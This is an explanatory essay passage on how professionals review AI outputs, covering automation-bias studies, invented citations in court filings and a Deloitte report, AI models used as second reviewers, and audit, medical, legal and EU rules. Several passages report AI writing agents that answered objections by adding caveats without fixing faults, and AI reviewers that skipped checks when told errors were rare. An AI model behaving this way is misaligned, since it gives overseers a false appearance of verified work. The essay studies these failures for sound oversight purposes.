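In a 2024 study, 50 doctors worked on difficult cases, and half of them could use GPT-4 (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*). The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. GPT-4 is now obsolete. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors improved with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

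Other trials test more directly what happens when the model is wrong. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* describes one with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into some of the recommendations. That group scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the group with sound advice, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The training did not fully protect the doctors from the errors. But no group worked without AI, so part of the gap could come from sound advice raising scores rather than from errors lowering them.

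The study closest to the contract tool is *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors then saw the assistant's answers and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers.

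The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. They switched answers 64% of the time when they were wrong and the assistant was right. They did not follow the assistant blindly, but when it wrongly contradicted a right answer, they still gave that answer up 35% of the time.

When the assistant was wrong, doctors kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought that no source supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought that at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. A doctor who already found the assistant's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously, in which case the citation did not change the doctor's mind.

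In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with help from an image-analysis AI. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. This corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Time pressure did not make these changes more common, but it seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger.

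Vaccaro and colleagues repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each step, so these figures need some of the same caution as other AI-assisted work.

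A firm may still have reason to keep the reviewer when the tool is more accurate. It seldom knows in advance whether the tool or the reviewer will do better on a new client's contracts. Average accuracy also does not reflect the size of errors, and a human reader may be more likely to notice the large ones. But a reviewer who overturns right answers as often as wrong ones adds no assurance, even if the firm documents the review carefully.

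### Auditors and the client's figure

Auditors have often shown the opposite bias. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which auditors received evidence that contradicted a client's complex estimate. Some learned that the evidence came from a human specialist at their firm, and others that it came from the firm's AI system. The AI group proposed smaller adjustments to the client's figure, particularly when management had based the estimate on relatively objective inputs. The experiment predates today's language models, and auditors may since have become used to AI.

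Opacity does not seem to be the main cause of aversion to AI advice. Researchers writing for the Illinois CPA Society (2026) expected experienced auditors to object to the "black box", but instead found that auditors who lacked the digital skills their firms now demand reacted defensively. In the experiments, as Gies College of Business (2026) describes them, some auditors wrote about their strongest professional skill and others about their weakest before working through a case with AI-supported advice. If threatened professional identity is the cause, a better explanation of the model would do little to reduce the aversion.

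Errors also damage trust in software more than trust in people. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla found that a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased reliance on an algorithm less than it increased reliance on a human adviser, and that this gap was larger for financial reporting than for running the business. So if an audit firm tells its staff that the tool finds 95% of clauses, they may rely on it less than that accuracy justifies.

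Teachers in Greece, by contrast, were more likely to accept an unfairly harsh grade if it was labelled as coming from an AI rather than a person, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. In the experiment, described in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), more than 1,300 education experts saw identical student work with a deliberately wrong grade, attributed to either an AI or a person.

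Perhaps people favour whichever answer is least trouble to accept. For the teachers and doctors, that was the AI's answer. For Commerford's auditors, accepting the AI's evidence meant a dispute with the client, which they could avoid by distrusting the AI. This is only a conjecture, but if it is right, the same auditor could be too trusting when the tool clears a contract and too sceptical when it flags one.

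The two biases can occur together. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgement. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A firm that responds to automation bias by telling staff to be more sceptical could therefore lead them to give the AI's predictions even less weight without getting them to put in more effort.

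### When an explanation helps

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. This may explain why explanations did so little for Bansal's crowd workers and Jabbour's clinicians. Highlighted words in a beer review do not settle whether the review is positive, because the reader still has to read the rest, and a coloured region on an X-ray does not establish pneumonia. The paper adds that for many tasks, no explanation could make checking easy.

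In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they gain by checking, and over-rely when checking takes almost as much effort as doing the task themselves. They tested this in five experiments with 731 participants, who had to find the way out of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In hard mazes, where following a proposed route was much quicker than finding one, explanations reduced over-reliance, but they made little difference in easy mazes. Larger rewards for accuracy also reduced over-reliance.

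This account fits the contract example well. A quotation makes a flag quick to check, so the manager is likely to check it, but no explanation makes an unflagged contract quick to check. If the account is right, the manager will be most tempted to skip checking the unflagged contracts, which are the ones that could contain a missed clause.

Chanda's results complicate this, because citations are easy to check and the doctors did check them. They verified that a source appeared to support the answer, which is easier to establish than whether the answer was right for the patient described. The manager could make the same mistake with clause 14.2 by overlooking a later amendment. An explanation has to make the *right* check easier. For instance, the tool could list every amendment to the clause beside the quotation.

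A common remedy is to have people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but it does not eliminate it. Chanda's doctors all answered first and still abandoned 17 of the 48 right answers that the assistant contradicted. For contracts, the firm can go further with reperformance, giving the reader a mixture of flagged and unflagged contracts without the flags. This takes longer because the reader works without the tool's quotations, but it gives the firm a judgement that the tool has not influenced.

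Fok and Weld also distinguish whether a reviewer followed the AI when it was right from whether following it was reasonable given what the reviewer knew at the time. Professional standards mostly concern reasonableness, so a reviewer can meet them and still miss an error. Experiments that count only right and wrong answers don't measure reasonableness.

### Rare errors and large workloads

Experiments of this kind usually give reviewers many errors to find, because a study with two errors in 1,000 cases would need a huge number of participants. Real tools are wrong less often, which makes the reviewer's job harder. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target object. People missed the target 7% of the time when it was in half of the images, and 30% of the time when it was in 1% of them.

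If the contract tool has missed 30 contracts among the 9,700, a random sample of 300 will contain about one. The manager may read 200 contracts before reaching it. The earlier example of a reader who recognises the clause only four times in five no longer seems pessimistic, although searching images differs from reading contracts.

Airport security has the same problem, and some screening machines insert images of fake weapons to keep staff alert and measure how many they find. The firm could mix contracts known to contain the clause into the manager's sample. These should be as difficult as the ones the tool really misses. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had altered some of the ratings. The experts detected 29% of the two-point alterations and 55% of the four-point ones. They often noticed that something was wrong with the AI's ratings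 but rarely changed their own. A procedure should therefore require reviewers to resolve their doubts, not just record them.

How much a reviewer has to read may also matter. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before the company adopts them) from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests. Each reviewer handled roughly twice as many as before, automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

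This looks like a decline in review, but the company did not have to undo or repair a larger share of changes than before. The data from He and colleagues fit several explanations. Human reviewers may never have caught many errors, automated reviews may have replaced them adequately, or the code may contain faults nobody has found yet. Reviewers may also approve a change without comment after reading it carefully. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, and it did not randomise who used the tools. It is good evidence that review can decline without anybody deciding it should, but weak evidence about how many errors got through.

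An audit firm faces the same pressure if its tool speeds up each engagement and partners take on more clients. The firm can easily record how long the manager spends on review, so it could at least see whether that time is falling.

### Failures in practice

Invented citations are the best-documented failure of review. In May 2025 Michael Wilner, a special master in a California insurance case, found that about nine of the 27 legal citations in a brief were wrong and that at least two of the decisions did not exist. A lawyer had used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at another firm, who used it in the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. Wilner wrote that the brief had nearly persuaded him before he looked up the decisions, and he ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public list of court cases involving material invented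 by AI had passed 500 entries by late 2025.

Even experts in AI can miss errors that an AI tool introduces. Fortune (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz, who leads a team developing AI for healthcare at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish the text of a paper, and the tool inserted a reference to a source that did not exist. He submitted the paper and learned of the problem from the journal.

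Lawyers have a duty to check citations, and each check takes only a minute or two, but these cases show that even quick checks prevent errors only if somebody does them. The cases don't establish how often reviewers fail, because the list contains only the invented citations that somebody noticed. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were correct or how many false citations lawyers removed before filing. It is also unusually easy to prove that a case was invented. A real case that a model has summarised wrongly would be harder to detect and might never reach such a list.

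In October 2025 Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a government report. The report was an assurance review of a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that it cited works that did not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report and disclosed that it had used a language model to prepare it. The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

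Neither Deloitte nor its client caught the errors, and an outside reader who knew the literature found them. The case doesn't establish that the analysis was wrong. The public also doesn't know who, if anyone, at Deloitte reviewed the references, so the case isn't evidence that trained reviewers looked carefully and still missed the errors.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report a case where expert review worked. They gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to unprincipled choices of data and to conclusions that did not follow from the evidence.

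These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, which few professionals have done before reviewing a colleague's file. They also knew that AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Both papers were obviously poor, so the study is weak evidence of whether experts would find one subtle error in good work. Ordinary peer review is less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues note that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated.

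### A second AI as reviewer

Firms are tempted to have a second model check the first one's work because human reviewers are slow and miss things. There is some evidence that this helps. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (plausible range 1.4 to 13.9). Because the group saw both the accuracy figure and the traffic light, the trial can't show how much each contributed.

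Researchers report similar benefits in checking manuscripts. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes pilots at two 2026 conferences that offered authors comments from a Google tool. About 92% of participants found the comments helpful, and 35% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took more than an hour to fix. These figures are self-reported and don't show how many gaps the tool missed. In Kirgis's study, AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, and never recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds. The agents writing the papers mostly responded by adding caveats, so detecting the faults was evidently not enough to get them fixed.

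AI reviewers can also check less carefully when told that the work is good. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) ran simulated reviews, apparently with language models as the reviewers, of drafts of which 30% were wrong. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer looked something up in the source material in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When the instructions put the rate at 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. Across the whole experiment, reviewers corrected the error every time they looked at a line that exposed it. The paper also cites a study of code review in which removing misleading labels restored detection, but warning the model about them did not. The firm should therefore keep the first tool's confidence and any note of a colleague's approval out of the second model's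 instructions.

A more basic problem is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one public set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models picking wrong answers independently at random would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) also found that models grading other models' answers favoured those similar to themselves.

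These results also limit what the traffic-light trial can show. The researchers planted the errors in ChatGPT's advice themselves, so there was no particular reason to expect the three other models to share them. A mistake of ChatGPT's own, perhaps caused by a misleading passage that many models had read in training, might well get a green light from all three. Tests with planted errors therefore probably overstate the value of a second model.

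The audit firm can measure how much the two models' errors overlap by running the second model on contracts that the first one got wrong. In the validation study, the tool missed 10 of the 200 contracts with the clause. If a second model finds 95% of clauses overall but only 4 of those 10, its overall score overstates what it adds. Ten cases are too few for a reliable estimate, because the true share of missed clauses that the second model would find could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The firm would have to collect missed contracts from many engagements, including those that only a human reader found, to judge how far it can rely on a second model's approval.

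## What do professional rules and regulators accept?

An audit firm that validates its contract tool, samples the results and trains its reviewers may still not know whether its regulator would accept the work. Most professional rules predate language models and deal with opacity only indirectly. The FRC, the UK audit regulator, accepted approximate explanations in its 2025 journal-testing example and has since gone into much more detail.

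### The FRC's three categories of risk

On 30 March 2026 the FRC published guidance on generative and agentic AI. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), no other audit regulator had issued such guidance, and the FRC was not responding to failures it had found in audits.

The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) divides the risks to an audit into three categories, one of which is deficient output from the tool. Language models can invent, omit or distort information, reason badly or contradict themselves, and small errors can grow as one component passes its output to the next.

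Another is that someone misuses a good output. For example, an auditor asks a tool to find and summarise any leases in a set of contracts, then treats the result as a full summary of the contracts, so nobody looks for other obligations in them.

The remaining risk is that the firm's method falls short of auditing standards even though the tool works and staff use it as instructed. This could easily happen with a tool that reads all 10,000 contracts, because it gives the firm some evidence about every contract, but the evidence about each may be weaker than an auditor would get by reading it. The FRC acknowledges that the two kinds of evidence may be impossible to compare numerically. It does not require an AI procedure to be as persuasive as the one it replaces, as long as the firm doesn't overstate what the procedure shows and the audit as a whole meets the standards.

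A firm may even accept a tool that sometimes fails badly, if audit risk still ends up lower than with the alternatives. Suppose that reading a sample by hand would miss a material misstatement 30% of the time. An AI procedure that covers every contract would miss it 10% of the time when the tool works properly and 60% of the time when its output is deficient, which happens in 15% of audits. The overall chance of a miss is

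0.85 × 10% + 0.15 × 60% = 17.5%

so the AI procedure is the better choice. These figures are invented, and a real firm would struggle to estimate them, especially the 60%.

### Four groups of mitigation

The FRC sorts the ways of reducing the risk of deficient output into four groups: system design and development, certification, staff education and governance, and human review and oversight.

Good design includes splitting a task into smaller steps, making the model cite its sources, leaving calculations to ordinary code, and controlling when updates take effect. The FRC also suggests having one model review another's work, and thinks a model can usefully review even its own output if the prompt gives it different priorities. Models often share mistakes, so a firm should measure how much these reviews help before relying on them.

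Education and governance cover when and how staff may use a tool. A firm might require staff to use a library of prompts that specialists have written and tested, which reduces risk but makes the tool less versatile. Human review means checking the final output. For agentic systems, it can also mean approving certain intermediate steps.

The FRC sets no minimum for any group, and the firm decides how much of each it needs. If a tool does consistently well in testing and staff know how to use it, they can review less. If staff write their own prompts, the firm's central tests are weaker evidence of how the tool will perform, so they may have to review more.

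To stop staff misreading outputs, the FRC suggests that a tool could explain them, for instance by showing "the chain of thought that led to the output". This wording implies that the written reasoning led to the output, which the hint experiments give good reason to doubt.

### Certification by use case

A UK quality management standard, ISQM (UK) 1, requires audit firms to run a system that gives reasonable assurance that their staff follow professional standards. Firms therefore often certify tools through an internal approval process. The FRC assumes that a firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so a certificate for finding rejection rights in sales contracts would not cover leases, although the firm could reuse some of the work.

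Certification usually covers a system's inputs, design and outputs. With a language model, the firm can't fully check the first two, because it usually can't get the training data and the supplier may not reveal how a component works. The FRC writes that being unable to evaluate a component's internal logic, or to get assurance about it from someone else, "does not inherently preclude the use of the component". This inability may, however, affect the type and amount of testing the firm does. The FRC takes the same view of missing training data.

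A UK audit firm may use an opaque model, but its confidence in the model has to come mainly from testing, not from following the model's reasoning. The FRC describes tests on ordinary cases, unusual cases, known weaknesses such as overconfidence, and a diverse range of other cases. It says the diverse range is needed because it is hard to predict where an opaque tool will do badly.

A firm may need to certify the tool again if an update materially changes its performance, the firm puts it to a new use, the tool makes a run of errors, the standards change, or enough time passes. The firm can also release a tool to a few teams before full certification. Those teams often carry out the full conventional procedure alongside the AI one, which gives the firm human answers to compare with the tool's.

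The guidance's weak point is that it leaves professionals to judge how many errors to tolerate and how serious they may be. Two firms could therefore certify the same tool at quite different error rates and both claim to have followed the guidance.

### The FRC's contract-review example

One of the two worked examples resembles the case of the 10,000 contracts. In it, a hypothetical firm audits revenue by testing a sample of contracts, and wants to use AI to focus the sample on the contracts most likely to cause errors.

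The tool splits each contract into numbered passages, then a language model extracts whatever a prewritten prompt asks for. Some of the extracted text indicates risk by itself, such as the word "refund" or an unusually long term. Other passages raise questions that need interpretation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer gradually, and the model evaluates each question with a separate prompt. Ordinary code combines the results into a risk score. Contracts that score above a threshold become the sample, and the auditor can see which indicators each one triggered.

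Before approving the tool, the firm tests the model on each prompt separately and tests the whole system on contracts from sectors that use different terminology. It includes some deliberately ambiguous contracts to see whether the model refers them to a person. Specialists check whether the weights and the threshold make sense for real and invented combinations of indicators.

To decide how well the tool must identify risky contracts, the firm considers how much assurance it needs about revenue, how much of that assurance will come from other procedures, and how thoroughly auditors will test each selected contract. It then sets the threshold accordingly. A lower threshold selects more contracts and misses fewer of the risky ones.

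The auditor considers only whether the tool's overall result fits what the team knows about the client. The FRC reasons that, because nobody checks the classification of each contract, the tool's performance in testing is a good proxy for its performance in use. This holds only if the test contracts resemble the client's, so the firm also sets criteria for which engagements may use the tool.

In the other example, a tool summarises board minutes, but the auditor still has to read the minutes themselves because the hypothetical firm doubted that current models could produce summaries of consistently high quality. Reading a year's minutes is also far less work than reading thousands of contracts.

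The contract example gives little protection against misses. While testing the high-scoring contracts, auditors must watch for signs that the others are riskier than expected. But reading flagged contracts mostly reveals false alarms, and the example includes no random sample of the low-scoring ones. The firm could reply that any risk-based sample leaves items unread and that it has other evidence about revenue. This is a fair defence of a tool that only selects a sample, but it does not help the manager who has to sign that 9,700 particular contracts contain no such clause.

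In the example, the auditor records in the audit file why the tool was suitable, which contracts it selected, which indicators those contracts showed, and what testing followed. The firm keeps the remaining documentation about the tool centrally. This fits the looser reading of ISA 230, under which the auditor's judgement is the decision to rely on the tool, although the FRC does not discuss that reading.

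### Practitioners' reactions

*How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), published by ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, reports mostly favourable reactions. Daniel Clark, who chairs ICAEW's technology board, found the three categories a useful place to start but was disappointed that automation bias got only "a single paragraph". The FRC mentions it elsewhere too, mostly to tell reviewers to be aware of it, but the trial with doctors who had AI training suggests that awareness may not be enough.

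Clark also wanted advice on dealing with suppliers, because most AI in auditing comes as a feature added to software that firms already use. Ian Pay, ICAEW's head of data analytics and technology, said the FRC writes for firms with their own technology and methodology specialists, which smaller firms don't have.

These are serious gaps. The FRC's answer to an opaque component is extra testing, but a ten-person firm using an AI button in its accounting software may have neither the test contracts nor a way to keep the model version unchanged. It could seek third-party assurance, but it would still be accountable. Barbour (2026) writes in *FRC issues new guidance to support audit firms using emerging AI technologies* that ultimate responsibility always rests with the human auditor.

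Konrad Bukowski-Kruszyna of the accounting firm RSM UK, who was in the working group that contributed to the guidance, told ICAEW that some readers had found it dense. He advises auditors to start with the examples. He also said that no firm can guarantee the right output every time, and that a firm that wants to analyse data should build a more rules-based tool alongside the AI.

### American audit rules and the international ethics code

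The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the US, amended its standards in June 2024 to deal with "technology-assisted analysis" of electronic information (PCAOB, 2024). The changes apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so many auditors are first applying them to 2026 accounts.

The amendments concentrate on what goes into an analysis and what the auditor does with the results. The PCAOB explains that when a client supplies electronic information it received from outside, the auditor must either test whether anyone has modified it or test the client's controls over it. If the analysis picks out items, the auditor should determine whether they indicate misstatements or weak controls, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB updates strengthen auditor accountability*. An older paragraph in the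 same standards forbids auditors to project results from specially selected items, such as those the contract tool flagged, onto the whole population.

These rules contain little about whether the tool itself is reliable. PCAOB member Christina Ho said in November 2025 that firms need "clear principle-based guidance" on validating and documenting AI models (Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Member Urges Agency to Catch Up on AI Advances* (2025)). In 2026 the board planned a research project on auditors' and companies' growing use of technology (Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026)). The American Institute of CPAs' standards board, which covers audits of private companies, is also considering guidance on generative and agentic AI (Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*).

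The international code of ethics for accountants covers the tool more directly. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants revised the code in 2023, and the changes took effect in December 2024. An accountant who intends to use the output of technology must determine whether that use is appropriate for the purpose. The code lists factors to consider, including whether anyone has suitably tested the technology for that purpose, whether the inputs are appropriate, what experience the accountant has had with it, and what controls the firm has over it.

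One of the code's factors is whether the accountant can "understand, use and explain" the technology, or has access to an expert who can. The code applies this factor to the technology and its suitability for the purpose, not to each output, so an expert could probably meet it by explaining how language models work in general, what the tests showed, and where the tool tends to fail. A stricter reading would rule out language models, since no expert can explain why one gave a particular answer, but this is only one of several factors.

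### Reviewing the basis of a medical recommendation

American law on medical software comes closest to requiring a reviewable basis for each result. Since 2016, it has excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a medical device. To be excluded, the software must work from medical information rather than images or continuous signals, and it must make recommendations to a health professional, not a patient. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that software that doesn't meet these conditions is regulated as a device. Developers of many devices need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them.

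*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the FDA's current interpretation. The FDA recommends that developers state the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, with enough detail about the data and clinical studies for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and which are missing. Developers may use another approach if it achieves the same end.

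In one example, software suggests treatments for advanced kidney disease based on clinical guidelines. It identifies the guidelines and shows how the patient's details match their criteria. A doctor can then check the match by comparing the guidelines with the patient's record, without knowing how the software found it.

At a public meeting in March 2026, an official said that software built on a language model may meet this criterion if it sufficiently enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026)).

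The FDA does not think urgent decisions leave enough time for such a review, because people over-rely on automated advice when they have to act quickly. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart problems may escape regulation, but software that predicts the risk over the next 24 hours is a device, as is software that raises an alarm for sepsis.

The 2026 guidance is more lenient in one respect. Software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the statutory test, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. This exception may worsen automation bias, because a doctor who sees one answer has no alternatives on the screen to compare it with.

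The test also depends on what the software is designed to let doctors do, which may differ from what they actually do. The FDA says developers may need to test usability, but at the March meeting an official said the agency had no specific recommendations on which tests would demonstrate independent review. The skin disease assistant might well satisfy the FDA's recommendations on paper, even though its citations did not stop doctors from abandoning right answers.

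FDA officials have also disagreed about opaque models in applications to the agency. Citeline's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI’s Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?* reports that some thought unexplainable models could be acceptable. Hilary Marston, the chief medical officer, said they could be a problem because FDA reviewers like to redo analyses. Her concern is partly about access, since a reviewer could rerun an opaque model if the applicant supplied it and the data.

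### Lawyers and surveyors

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model ethics rules that most states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies them to generative AI. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but they do not need to become experts. How much they have to verify depends on the tool and the task.

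In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarise many long contracts would not necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer had earlier compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. The ABA does not say how large that set should be, but its size matters. By the rule of three, 30 accurate summaries rule out only an error rate above about 10%.

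But for court filings, the ABA expects lawyers to check the citations and correct any errors before they file, no matter how well the tool did in earlier tests. Later state opinions have generally followed the same approach. For example, Opinion 705 (2025) of the Texas ethics committee tells lawyers to verify what a generative tool produces.

The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) has written a mandatory standard, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Surveying Practice*, which took effect on 9 March 2026. It applies when an AI output has a material effect on a surveyor's service. Surveyors need a basic knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, including the risks of bias and wrong answers. Firms must investigate a system before using it, keep a register of risks, and tell clients in writing when they intend to use AI.

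Surveyors must also judge whether an output is reliable enough for its purpose and record the decision in writing, with their assumptions and concerns. For a £10 million office valuation, a surveyor could compare the figure with recent sales and record why any difference is reasonable. Where a system produces too many outputs to assess individually, as with automated valuations of thousands of homes, RICS accepts regular checks of random samples.

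### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, screen job applicants or help judges apply the law. Auditing is not among the listed high-risk uses, so a tool that auditors use to read sales contracts would ordinarily not have to meet them.

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, limits and foreseeable risks. Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

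Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Article 86 also gives people seriously affected by certain high-risk decisions the right to ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that its system rated their debts as too high and that a loan officer agreed. The article does not require the bank to explain the model's computation, but the bank would need some evidence that the debts really were the main reason, and a SHAP chart would be weak evidence.

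### Requirements compared

| Rule | What the professional must understand | What needs checking | Who answers for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRC guidance | The tool's purpose, scope and known weaknesses | Test results for each use; outputs, to the extent that risk remains | The audit firm and the individual who signs |
| PCAOB amendments | The purpose of the procedure and the source of the data | The data or the controls over it; items the analysis picks out | The auditor |
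| Accountants' ethics code | The technology and its suitability, if necessary through an expert | Testing, inputs and controls | The accountant |
| FDA, exempt software | The sources, data and methods behind a recommendation | Each recommendation, against the clinician's own judgement | The clinician |
| FDA, medical devices | How to use the device as labelled | The developer's evidence, which the FDA reviews for many devices | The developer for the device; the clinician for the treatment |
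| ABA opinion | What the tool can and cannot do | As much as the tool and task require; every citation in a court filing | The lawyer |
| RICS standard | How AI systems work and fail, in outline | The reliability of each material output, or random samples at high volume | The surveyor and the firm |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's capacities and limits, and how to read its output | The system before sale; its operation in use | The provider for the system; the user organisation for its use |

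### Reviewable results or tested methods

None of these rules requires a professional to follow a model's computation, but they differ in what they accept instead. For exempt medical software and court filings, the professional must be able to check the basis of each result. Testing can replace most of that checking in the FRC's contract example, the ABA's contract summaries and high-volume surveying. American bank supervisors also accept benchmarking instead of theoretical analysis for some models.

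There are good reasons to want a reviewable basis when a mistake would harm one person. A low average error rate doesn't help a patient who gets the wrong drug, and someone who wants to contest a decision needs to know what it was based on. A doctor who reviews the basis may also notice something relevant that the software did not have. Exempt medical software reaches hospitals without FDA review as a device, so the doctor's review is the main remaining safeguard.

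Testing makes more sense when there are too many results to review, or when the professional's statement is about a total and allows a tolerance. It may also be the only option, because suppliers often won't disclose how a model works and could not explain each answer. Urgency is another reason to test, since the FDA's approach to sepsis alarms implies that if a doctor has no time to check the advice, somebody has to establish beforehand that the software works.

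The same professional can therefore face both kinds of rule. A lawyer may rely on a tested tool to summarise 10,000 contracts for a client, but has to look up each case the tool cites in a brief.

Neither review nor testing is enough by itself, because reviewers miss errors and test results may not carry over to new cases. It would be safer to require testing in every case, and also a basis that reviewers can check wherever one wrong result could do serious harm. The FDA comes fairly close to this for exempt software, since it asks developers, but does not require them, to describe their validation results alongside the basis of each recommendation.

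Almost all of these rules leave the professional responsible for the finished work, even when a supplier has withheld the information needed to check the tool. RICS deals with this partly by having firms ask suppliers in writing about matters such as data quality, bias and liability before they use a system. If the answers are poor, the firm can test the system further itself or choose another, but a small firm has little power to make a large developer reveal more.

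## How have courts treated analysis that cannot be explained?

Judges can order a developer to disclose material that a small firm could never get through negotiation, and they can exclude a result from a trial. Most of the law on when to do either was developed for human experts, and courts are still working out how it applies to software.

### Daubert and Rule 702

Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw or heard. Experts may also give opinions, for example that a drug caused a birth defect, and jurors often can't tell whether such an opinion is sound. For most of the 20th century, American judges screened these opinions by asking whether the expert's field generally accepted the method behind them. That test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court rejected evidence from an early lie detector.

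The US Supreme Court replaced the test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Trial judges now have to decide for themselves whether the expert's method is reliable. They can consider whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards for using it, and whether the field accepts it. None of these factors is decisive. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court added that a judge may exclude an opinion if only the expert's word connects it to the data.

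Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires the party offering an expert to show that, more likely than not, the testimony (a) will help the jury, (b) rests on sufficient facts or data, (c) comes from reliable principles and methods, and (d) reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

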